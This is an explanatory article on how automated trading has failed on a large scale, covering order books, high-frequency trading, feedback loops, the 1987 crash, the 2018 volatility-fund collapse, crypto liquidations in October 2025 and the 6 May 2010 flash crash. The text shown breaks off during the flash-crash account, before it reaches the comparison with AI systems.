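# Large failures of automated trading, and whether AI systems that deal with people could fail in the same way

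## How an automated market works

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other financial assets. Some programs choose what to trade and when, while others only carry out a person's decision. The practice spread from the 1980s as exchanges moved from trading floors to computers, and it is now the usual way to trade in the large markets.

Automated trading has also gone wrong on a large scale several times. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Allen (2018) wrote in *The SEC as Financial Stability Regulator* that the crash alerted regulators to the potential for very fast trading to generate shocks and transmit them through the financial system.

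Some people see this history as a warning about artificial intelligence. They argue that automated trading has repeatedly failed on a large scale, that these failures nearly destabilised the global economy, and that similar failures may reach automated systems that deal with people rather than prices. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could accept that every crash happened and still doubt that the world economy was ever in danger, or that we can learn much from a market crash about a program that talks to customers. All three claims depend on how a market turns orders into prices.

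### The order book

According to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, an investor places an ordinary share order with a broker, who routes it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not an exchange) or a dealer who trades off-exchange. In Europe, around 75–80% of equity volume still traded on public order books between 2022 and 2025, according to the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2026).

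An order book lists the standing offers to buy and sell at an exchange, by price and quantity. Here is one for an invented share.

| Bids (buyers) | Shares wanted | Offers (sellers) | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | $10.02 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 300 | $10.03 | 400 |
| $9.98 | 500 | $10.05 | 500 |
| $9.95 | 400 | $10.08 | 600 |
| $9.90 | 1,200 | $10.12 | 1,000 |

Every line in the table consists of limit orders, which specify the worst price their owner will accept and wait to be filled. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best orders on the other side, then against the next best when those run out.

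Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares. The first 200 go to the buyers at $10.00, the next 300 at $9.99 and the next 500 at $9.98. The last 200 go at $9.95, where buyers wanted 400, so bids for 200 shares remain at that price. The seller receives $11,977, or about $9.98 a share, but the best bid has dropped from $10.00 to $9.95, a fall of 0.5%, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer (the spread) has widened from 2 cents to 7. The price moved because the order was large compared with the bids near the top of the book, not because anyone learned something new about the company.

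Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. The same example shows how it affects the size of a price fall. If every bid in the table were half the size, the same order would use up all the bids at the top four prices and most of those at $9.90, so the best bid would fall by 10 cents instead of 5.

Even the biggest markets can have few orders at a given instant. Zigrand, Cliff and Hendershott use foreign exchange as an example in a paper within *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2011), a review for the British government. Foreign exchange trading exceeded $4 trillion a day, yet by their figures trading in a major currency pair, such as the euro and the dollar, averaged only $2.7 million a second. A large enough order could move the price temporarily, depending on how many other orders were in the market at that moment.

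Much of the depth in a book comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. A market maker who buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 makes 2 cents a share. If the price drops between the two trades, the market maker is left with shares worth less than they cost. Market makers usually protect themselves by widening the spread, bidding for fewer shares or cancelling their bids altogether. Traders can withdraw a bid at any moment before someone trades against it, so the depth on the screen may not be there when a large seller arrives.

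### Orders that follow a rule

Large investors therefore try not to send an order for 1,200 shares into a book with bids for only 200 at the best price. They use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them over time. Six orders of 200 shares could each sell at $10.00 if new buyers refill the best bid after each sale. If they don't, the program sells to lower and lower bids, much as the single order did, but more slowly.

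Another kind of order, the stop order, is an instruction to sell (or buy) once the price reaches a chosen level. Investors often use one to limit a loss. In the first version of the example, the last shares sold at $9.95. Suppose another investor had left a stop order to sell 200 shares if the price fell to $9.96 or below. The trade at $9.95 triggers that order, which fills the remaining demand for 200 shares at $9.95, and the best bid drops to $9.90. This second sale doubles the fall, and it happened only because the price had already fallen.

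Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position than one's own funds would buy, has a similar effect. Suppose an investor buys 1,000 of these shares at $10.00 with $2,000 of savings and an $8,000 loan, and the lender requires the investor's own stake to stay above 15% of the position's value. If the price falls to $9.41, the shares are worth $9,410 and the stake has shrunk to $1,410, just under the limit. This triggers forced liquidation, the automatic sale of a borrower's position when its collateral no longer suffices. A fall of about 6% has therefore put 1,000 more shares on the market, whatever the investor thinks the company is worth.

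None of this requires unusual speed. A clerk with a telephone could carry out a stop order or sell a defaulting client's shares. But programs do this without delay and for thousands of accounts at once.

### What high-frequency traders do

High-frequency trading is, roughly, automated trading that holds positions very briefly and depends on speed. The US Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) noted that the term had no universal or legal definition, and that neither the SEC nor the regulator of most US derivatives trading had specifically defined it. The report described trades made within millionths or thousandths of a second.

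The French regulator identifies high-frequency traders by how fast they cancel their orders. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) explains that a firm can qualify by cancelling at least 500,000 orders that each lasted less than a tenth of a second, with the top percentile of lifetimes under 500 microseconds. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so the firm cancels these orders before any human trader could respond.

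To gain such speeds, firms pay to install their servers close to the exchange's trading system, a practice called co-location. Very small delays matter to them. In 2017 the American exchange Amex began deliberately delaying the round trip of each message by 700 microseconds. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that high-frequency trading in the stocks listed there then fell by 3% to 5% relative to stocks listed elsewhere.

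Firms use this speed for different strategies. Japan's Financial Services Agency, which registers these firms as high-speed traders, classifies their strategies in the Japanese edition of its regular survey, *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025). In market making, a firm posts bids and offers and earns the spread. In arbitrage, it trades on price gaps between related securities, or between two markets for the same security. In a directional strategy, it bets on short-term price movements. The profit on each trade is typically small, according to an explainer by the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), so these strategies need a great many trades.

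Arbitrage that exploits out-of-date orders matters especially for the argument about stability. If news makes the share in the example order book worth $10.10, the four lowest offers, from $10.02 to $10.08, are out of date. Their owners rush to cancel them while fast traders rush to buy, and whoever is a few microseconds faster wins. In a sample of 120 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, Ibikunle and colleagues counted an average of 68 such opportunities per stock per day. Market makers who keep losing these races charge everyone a wider spread to cover the loss, or post fewer orders.

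High-frequency trading can therefore be good or bad for liquidity, depending on whether it supplies liquidity or takes it. The same study found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the kind that supplies liquidity went with spreads 28% narrower, and an equal rise in the kind that takes liquidity went with spreads 38% wider. These estimates assume that a stock's past price affects its spread only through high-frequency trading, once the other measured factors are held constant. Nobody can test that assumption directly, and the researchers put more weight on the direction of the two effects than on their size.

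### How much of the market is high-frequency trading

Japan publishes unusually good figures on high-speed trading because its law requires the firms to register. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), 55 firms were registered at the end of June 2025. That month they accounted for 32% of share trading by value on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the low end of a 32–37% range over the previous year and a half. On the Osaka Exchange, where futures and options trade, their share was about 35–50%.

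High-speed traders account for a much larger share of order messages than of the money traded. In Tokyo they sent about 75% of new share orders and made about 85% of cancellations. In Osaka they sent around 99% of all orders.

In the Tokyo data, market making made up only around 15% of high-frequency firms' trading by value, and directional bets around 45%. These figures also count against the common view of the firms as simply fast market makers. Some large investors complain about the effects of this trading. In Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT*, Ako Nishi, a trader at JP Morgan Asset Management, said she found it very difficult to secure liquidity in Japanese shares and named the high market share of high-frequency trading as one factor.

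Estimates for other places depend heavily on how high-frequency trading is defined. ESMA measured its share of European Union trading in two ways, using 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note, describes the sample. The first method counted only firms that identify as high-frequency traders, which accounted for 24% of the value traded, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. The second counted fast activity in each stock, whoever was behind it, so it included investment banks and gave 43%. By number of orders, the two results were 58% and 76%.

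In 2016, the Congressional Research Service cited estimates that high-frequency trading made up roughly 55% of US share volume, but public data do not show which trades involve a high-frequency firm. Ibikunle and colleagues used a private Nasdaq dataset for 2009 that does show this, and found that high-frequency traders took liquidity in 33% of volume and supplied it in 25%. Adding these figures to get 58% would be wrong, because a trade between two such firms appears in both. The Japanese method counts the buying and selling sides of each trade separately, which would put the Nasdaq share at about 29%, close to Tokyo's 32% in 2025. Part of the difference between estimates of "a third of the market" and "more than half" therefore comes from how trades are counted.

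The size of automated trading doesn't by itself show that it does harm. Zigrand and colleagues reported in 2011 that research had so far found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility, but they warned that the data were poor and that much of its growth had coincided with the financial crisis. Averages over ordinary days are also a poor guide to the few hours in which a market fails. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that automated trading as a whole had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types of it may make periods of unusual stress worse.

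### Slower programs, and how things go wrong

The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes high-frequency trading as a subset of algorithmic trading, and many people use the terms that way. Some algorithmic trading doesn't require beating competitors by microseconds. An execution algorithm may spend hours selling a pension fund's shares, and a quantitative fund may use a model to choose its portfolio and then hold it for days or weeks.

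People often lose sight of this after a crash. The analyst Spencer Mindlin said in Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims* that high-frequency trading is "something that people throw under the bus" after any disruption. The article listed Facebook's troubled stock-market debut among the events blamed on such traders, but the exchange's own software was at fault that day. The selling programs of the 1987 crash worked over minutes and hours, and most of the funds that lost heavily together in August 2007 were not trying to trade faster than others. A rule aimed only at the fastest traders would not have covered either case.

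The large failures share a small set of mechanisms, which often occur together. A fall in price can trigger rule-based sales, which push the price down further. Liquidity can vanish when market makers cancel their bids faster than new buyers arrive. Faulty software can send thousands of unintended orders before anyone shuts it off. False inputs, such as a fabricated news report, can cause programs to trade on an event that never happened, even when the programs work as designed. And many systems can act alike because their owners relied on similar models or data, so that all of them try to sell at once and few are left to buy.

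## Programs that sell because prices have fallen

In the example order book, one stop order turned a fall of 5 cents into a fall of 10. That second sale could have triggered another stop order at a lower price, and then another. Whether such a chain dies out or keeps growing depends on how much selling each fall triggers and how far that selling lowers the price.

### The feedback gain

Suppose that every 1% fall in a market sets off $3 billion of automatic sales, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.2%. A 1% fall then leads to a further fall of 3 × 0.2% = 0.6%. The feedback gain, g, is this further fall for each unit of the original one:

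g = (sales set off per 1% fall) × (percentage price fall per unit sold)

Here g is 0.6. Now suppose bad news lowers prices by 2%. The first round of automatic sales takes off another 1.2%, the second 0.72% and the third about 0.43%. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the last, so the rounds add up to a geometric series:

total fall = initial shock × (1 + g + g² + …) = initial shock / (1 − g)

With a shock of 2% and a gain of 0.6, the total fall is 2% / (1 − 0.6) = 5%. The news accounts for 2 percentage points of that and the programs for the other 3.

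The total grows very quickly as g approaches 1. If market makers cancel a third of their bids, each $1 billion of sales might lower the price by 0.3% instead of 0.2%. g then rises to 0.9, and the same news lowers the price by 20%, even though the selling programs are the same.

When g reaches 1, each round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. In practice, prices don't fall to zero, because g changes as they fall. The programs run out of things to sell, investors who don't follow such a rule start to buy once prices look low enough, or an exchange stops trading.

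### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other institutions took up in the 1980s, sells shares as the market falls so that a portfolio never drops below a chosen floor. One simple version sets the amount held in shares by a formula:

exposure = 3 × (value − floor)

For example, a portfolio worth 100 might have a floor of 80. The cushion above the floor is 20, and the program holds three times the cushion in shares, which is 60, and the other 40 in cash. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the portfolio 94. The cushion is now 14 and the target for shares is 42, so the program sells 12.

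The program sells twice what the portfolio has just lost. The loss of 6 lowers the target by 18, but falling prices have already reduced the holding by 6, which leaves 12 to sell. After another 10% fall it would sell 8.4, since it now has fewer shares. The program also has to sell quickly, because if the market fell by a third before it could trade, the loss on 60 of shares would be 20, the whole cushion.

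Most of the programs in use in 1987 worked from a different formula. They imitated a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. According to McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, too few people traded put options on share indices at the time for large investors to buy them instead. The two kinds of program sell different amounts at each price, but both sell after a fall and buy after a rise.

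This plan is sensible for one investor, but it causes trouble when many follow it, because each of them needs somebody else to buy. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* reran a well-known simulation by Kim and Markowitz in which some investors follow a floor rule. When a high proportion of investors followed the rule, prices moved in near-regular cycles. A simulation like this can show that the strategy can destabilise a market, but not how much it did so on a particular day.

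### October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reconstructed the crash from records of individual trades. The crash began on Wednesday 14 October with news of a US trade deficit about $1.5 billion worse than markets expected and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%.

Institutions then had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance. Under a typical model, an insurer would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, so the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could guess at this backlog of sales, and some sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

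On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. That day they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, which was over 40% of futures volume excluding the floor's own market makers. Three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of these sales. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

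Programs were far from the only sellers. In the Brady Commission's sample of large institutions on the New York Stock Exchange that day, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. Some of the mutual funds had to raise cash because customers were withdrawing money. People made the decisions to sell at those funds, and they too sold with little regard to price.

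The next day provides a rough test of the insurers' effect on prices. The Chicago futures market halted at 12:15 p.m., which stopped most of them from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Their absence can't explain the whole rebound, because the halt also meant that people no longer saw the very low futures prices that had been scaring them away from buying shares. The Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply the financial system with cash, and the fall ended in the afternoon as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

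The commission estimated that the insurers' formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode, much more than the insurers managed to carry out.

### How much the programs explain

Many economists thought these sums were too small to matter. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that the sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of all US shares. They asked whether sales that small could lower the market by 20%.

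*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) argues that portfolio insurance could have caused much of the 1987 crash. The paper estimates that portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion over four trading days. Under the conventional assumption that selling 1% of all shares lowers the price by 1%, those sales would have lowered prices by 0.63%. The paper's own model predicts a fall of 16.77%, while the actual fall from 14 to 20 October was 32%.

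They reason that time effectively passes faster in a busy market. They estimate that one day in the whole share market contains as much trading activity as 225 days in a typical less liquid stock. An order for 5% of a day's volume in the whole market is therefore like an order for more than eleven days' volume in that stock, and should move the price a lot.

If a 10% fall required $12 billion of sales, each 1% required $1.2 billion. On the conventional assumption, $1 billion of sales lowered prices by about 0.05%, so the feedback gain, g, was about 0.06 and the programs would barely have mattered. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, $1 billion lowered prices by about 1.2% and g was roughly 1.5, enough for a runaway fall. Because the insurers sold less than a third of what their models required before the weekend, the gain in those first days would have been under 0.5 on the same figures. The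 delay that left a backlog for Monday also slowed the fall until then. This arithmetic is rough, but it shows that the two sides disagree about price impact and hardly at all about how much the insurers sold.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's model has a mixed record on other crashes. It predicts a 46% fall for October 1929, when prices fell 25%, and a 6% fall for a large futures sale on 22 October 1987, when prices fell 22%. It also applies estimates from trades in individual stocks between 2001 and 2005 to an entire market in 1987. Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff, so his support for its view isn't fully independent. Still, the conventional estimate is even further off, predicting a fall of about 1% in 1929 and almost none on 22 October.

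The strongest evidence against blaming the programs is that markets in other countries fell too. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. The United States, where portfolio insurance was concentrated, had the fifth-smallest fall measured in local currency. Several Asian markets dropped sharply on 19 October before New York opened. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Roll found little sign that computerised trading affected how far a country's market fell, but that markets with a more volatile past fell further.

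One reply is that other markets were reacting to New York, which had already fallen about 10% the week before. The Brady Commission called their reaction predictable, given New York's dominance. That might explain why they fell, but it doesn't easily explain why so many fell further than New York, where the programs were selling.

Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, raised a different doubt. He suspected that many users of portfolio insurance would have done something similar without it, because people have always sold to limit their losses. In his survey just after the 1987 crash, 10.2% of institutional investors said they had some policy of selling to stop losses, while 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance. We can learn little about the money involved from a count of institutions, though, because three firms made most of the insurers' futures sales.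 Shiller also found that about half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before the 1987 crash.

Portfolio insurance seems to have made US stocks fall faster and probably further, but it doesn't seem to explain the worldwide crash. The SEC took a similar view at the time. In a passage that Shiller quotes, it called strategies involving futures "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines", but not the sole cause.

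### Funds that rebalance every day

A leveraged fund promises its investors a fixed multiple, L, of each day's return on some index. To keep that promise, the fund must hold L times its assets in the index at the start of every day. This is the same as the portfolio-insurance formula with L in place of 3 and a floor of zero, so it also leads to buying after rises and selling after falls. At the end of a day, the fund has to trade

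trade = L(L − 1) × assets × return

where a positive number means buying. For example, a fund with $100 million and L = 2 holds $200 million of shares. If the market falls by 10%, the holding shrinks to $180 million and the assets to $80 million. The new target is $160 million, so the fund sells $20 million, as the formula says.

An inverse fund, which rises when the index falls, has L = −1. L(L − 1) is 2 for both this fund and the leveraged fund, so they trade in the same direction and don't cancel each other out. Suppose an inverse fund with $100 million has sold short $100 million of futures, which means that it profits if they fall and must eventually buy them back. If the futures rise by 10%, its short position grows to $110 million and its assets shrink to $90 million. To make the two equal again, it must buy back $20 million of futures because the price has gone up.

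On 5 February 2018 this happened in volatility futures. These contracts follow the VIX, an index of how much option prices imply US shares will move over the next month. The VIX usually jumps when shares fall. In the calm years before 2018, many investors had bet against volatility by buying products with L = −1. Others had bet on it through products with L = 2. Both kinds of product had to buy futures whenever volatility rose, and they did so near the end of the trading day, at a time other traders knew in advance.

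That Monday the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell by 4.1%, far less than in the 1987 crash. The VIX, however, more than doubled, from 17 to 37, and the futures that the products followed rose by about 96%. After such a rise, an inverse fund that began the day with $1 billion has $40 million left and must buy back $1.92 billion of futures. Its purchases push the price higher, which adds to its losses and to the amount it still has to buy. The largest inverse product, a Credit Suisse note known by its ticker, XIV, lost about 96% of its value in a day, and the bank closed it later that month.

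ProShares, which managed a competing inverse fund, cut that fund's multiple from −1 to −0.5 and the multiple of its leveraged volatility fund from 2 to 1.5. In both cases L(L − 1) drops from 2 to 0.75, so for the same assets and the same move, each fund now trades less than half as much, and the feedback gain is much lower. Investors can still use the funds to make a smaller bet on volatility.

### Forced liquidation in October 2025

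Portfolio insurers and leveraged funds choose their own selling rules, but in forced liquidation a lender or an exchange imposes the rule on the borrower. Crypto-asset exchanges do this automatically at any hour. Most of the borrowing on these exchanges is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. A trader whose position is ten times the money put up loses all of that money if the price falls by about 10%.

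On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto-asset prices collapsed. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) gives the widely used figure of over $19 billion in positions liquidated within 24 hours. Nobody can fully check that total because Binance, a major exchange, no longer publishes data on its individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

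The way exchanges valued collateral made matters worse. Traders can often post other crypto-assets instead of cash. Binance accepted USDe, a token designed to stay close to a dollar, and valued it at the price in its own order book. During the crash that price dropped to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. A trader who had posted 10,000 of these tokens then had about $6,500 of collateral instead of $10,000, and could face liquidation even if the futures position had lost nothing. If Binance then sold the collateral into the same thin order book, the sale would lower the valuation again for everyone who had posted the token.

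Binance later paid $283 million in reimbursements. It also said it would take into account what holders could redeem such tokens for, and would set a minimum price for USDe in the index it uses for valuation. A brief shortage of buyers on one exchange should then have less effect on the value of a trader's collateral.

When a bankrupt trader's collateral doesn't cover the loss, someone else has to bear the rest. Many exchanges keep a backstop fund for this. If the fund isn't enough, they turn to autodeleveraging, in which a program closes the positions of traders on the winning side and uses some of their profits to cover what remains. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), by Tarun Chitra, describes it as a last resort that passes losses to the winners by a public rule. On 10 October, Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this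 way, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). It closed most of them within five minutes.

Autodeleveraging matches winners directly with losers, so it keeps those sales out of the order book. But a winning position is sometimes half of a hedge. A trader who owns $1 million of Bitcoin may have sold $1 million of Bitcoin futures to cancel the risk. If the exchange closes the futures position during a crash, the trader is fully exposed to the falling price and may sell the Bitcoin.

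Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's public records to estimate the feedback gain during a crash, which is the price fall per dollar of forced sales multiplied by the forced sales per unit of price fall. The gain was about 0.03 on the previous day, rose to almost 0.2 in the half hour when the crash began, and then fell again. A gain of 0.2 makes a shock only 1.25 times as large. On this evidence, the crash on Hyperliquid was mainly the effect of a huge shock on positions that were already close to liquidation, rather than a chain reaction. Of the forced selling after the crash began, 88% took place within 30 minutes.

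The backstop fund helps explain the low figure. In the worst minute, Hyperliquid liquidated $641 million of positions, but the fund took on $576 million of them and only $64 million reached the order book. Garcia Seuma expects higher gains on exchanges without such a fund.

A second calculation in the same paper compares the $644 million of forced sales on the order book in the first half hour with the $733 million over the whole crash, which implies a gain of 0.12. This is weaker evidence because it counts all the forced sales in the first half hour as the initial shock, when some of them must have been reactions to earlier ones.

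Garcia Seuma also found that the gain before a fall didn't predict how severe the fall would be. One likely reason is that the gain changes so much during a crash. In October 2025 the cost of trading against Hyperliquid's order book rose to three to nine times its usual level for six major crypto-assets, while traders' open positions shrank by 45% to 70%. Higher trading costs raise the gain, while smaller positions lower it by leaving less to liquidate.

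The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its measurements of the gain cover only one exchange, Hyperliquid, on one day. Prices on different exchanges move together, so forced sales on Binance can trigger liquidations on Hyperliquid. Hyperliquid's records would show those sales only as part of the outside shock, so the gain across all exchanges could have been much higher than 0.2.

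## The crash of 6 May 2010

In October 2025 a tariff announcement gave traders an obvious reason to sell, but the crash of 6 May 2010 is harder to explain. US share prices lost more than 5% and regained most of it in little over half an hour, with no news of matching size in that time. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. It appeared almost five months after the crash, and people have argued about its explanation ever since.

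### A nervous market and a large seller

The day opened with bad news about European government debt, and the price of insurance against a Greek default rose. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%, which was poor but not remarkable. The E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500, has a higher dollar trading volume than any other US share-index product. The bids in its order book had fallen more sharply than the Dow, from almost $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

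At 2:32 p.m. a fund-management company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares that it owned. The official report doesn't name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that news reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, based in Kansas.

The company used an execution algorithm whose only target was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The company set no minimum price or duration for the sale, and the program finished in about 20 minutes. It had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

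### Why a volume target was dangerous

Selling a fixed share of volume is usually a cautious way to trade. The program sells slowly when the market is quiet and faster when it is busy. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and if they exchange 100,000, it sells 9,000.

Trading volume includes sales to buyers who resell almost immediately. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to a second fast trader, who sells them to a pension fund. The exchange records 300 contracts of volume, but only the pension fund has taken on the risk for longer than a few seconds. The program's own sales have therefore raised the volume that determines how much it sells next.

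A simplified model shows how far this can go. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and let k be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, including the first sale. Then

volume this minute = B + k × 0.09 × volume in the previous minute

and, if B and k stay the same, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09k). Take B as 10,000. If each contract changes hands once, volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells about 1,640 a minute. At ten times, volume climbs towards 100,000 and the program's sales towards 9,000, even though the unrelated trading is still only 10,000. Above about eleven times, volume has no level at which to settle.

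This is the feedback gain from portfolio insurance with volume in place of price, and here too the total grows very quickly as the gain (0.09k) gets close to 1. The model leaves out a lot. For example, B rose on its own that afternoon as frightened people traded more. But *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, later revised), a study of CFTC trading records, found that volume per minute was nearly eight times higher during the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery than earlier in the day. A program that follows a volume target sells about eight times as fast in such a market, whether or not there are eight times as many willing buyers.

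### The fall and the five-second pause

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts the program sold. But they don't hold positions for long, and soon they were selling too. The E-mini fell by about 3% from the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. They were passing the same contracts among themselves, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. The E-mini fell a further 1.7% in those 14 seconds. Under the 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would add about 2,400 to the program's sales target for the next minute.

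By 2:45:28 the book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32, or roughly 43 a second. At that pace it alone could have used up the remaining bids in under 25 seconds if nobody had posted new ones.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. An automatic safeguard pauses trading when the next trade would set off a chain of stop orders that would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent, in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then restarted trading with the same kind of auction it uses to open the market each day, which matches waiting orders at a single price.

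The E-mini began to recover soon afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues measured a fall of 5.1% between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28, and a rise of 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause had broken the chain of stop orders and let buyers post bids before anyone could sell to them. The timing fits the view that the pause ended the fall, but this was a single event, and bargain hunters might have arrived a few seconds later anyway. The same safeguard had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

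The selling program kept running as prices recovered. It had about 40,000 contracts left to sell when trading resumed, and it finished at around 2:51. It therefore sold more than 6,000 contracts a minute while prices were rising, compared with about 2,600 a minute while they were falling.

### From futures to individual shares

The fall had already reached the stock market by then. As in 1987, arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 and whose own shares trade on an exchange (an exchange-traded fund, or ETF). SPY also fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

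The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms set their systems to stop automatically if prices move too far too fast, so that a person can check what is happening. On 6 May these pauses went off at many firms at about the same time. Staff then had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real, how much they had lost and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades. Cancellation was a serious worry, because a firm that bought shares at a very low price and resold them could have its purchase cancelled and still owe the shares to its buyer.

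Delays in market data added to the doubt. Quotes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reached the combined public feed late, with time stamps that made them look current, while firms that paid for the exchange's own feed could see newer prices. A system designed to be cautious stops trading a share when two sources give different prices for it. The regulators' staff found that uncertainty about data affected firms' decisions, though they didn't consider the delays a primary cause of the crash.

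Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller bids, and some didn't come back until later. Others, which normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where there were already too few bids. As with portfolio insurance, pausing causes trouble when many firms do it together, because each firm relies on the bids that the others withdraw.

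Differences between exchanges may also have mattered. The NYSE slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed. Orders could go to those exchanges instead, where there might be even fewer bids. Just before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for ETFs, because they believed it was responding too slowly. The CFTC and SEC staffs wrote in their preliminary report that people disagreed about the NYSE's slow mode. Some thought it drove orders into thinner markets, and others thought it gave buyers time to return.

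With the real bids gone, some sellers traded against stub quotes. Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, and a firm that didn't want to trade could meet that duty with a stub quote, a placeholder such as a bid of one cent or an offer at $100,000. Orders don't normally trade at those prices, but market orders and triggered stop orders can when nothing else is left in the book. If the only bid left in the example order book had been a placeholder at one cent, the 1,200 shares that sold for $11,977 would have sold for $12. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent that afternoon, and a few trades in other shares were at almost $100,000.

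The trades against these stub quotes did not come only from careless small investors. The preliminary report estimated that short sales, in which traders sell borrowed shares, made up about 70% of these trades between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes.

About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to the preliminary report. ETFs were hit hardest, making up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. One likely reason is that a market maker in an ETF usually offsets its risk by trading the shares in the fund. If those shares have no dependable price, neither does the ETF, and the market maker has good reason to stop trading both.

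Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening. The 60% cutoff was arbitrary. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold it for $17 had to accept the loss.

### Was the seller large enough?

According to the official account, a large automatic sale hit a market already short of buyers, fast trading raised the volume and so sped up the sale, and arbitrage and automatic pauses spread the damage to shares. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, likewise wrote the next day in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

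The regulators had found little support for simpler explanations. An early rumour blamed a "fat finger" error, a mistyped order for shares in Procter & Gamble. But those shares fell sharply only after the E-mini had, so such an order couldn't have started the crash. Their staff also found no evidence of hacking or terrorism, though in May they couldn't yet completely rule out either.

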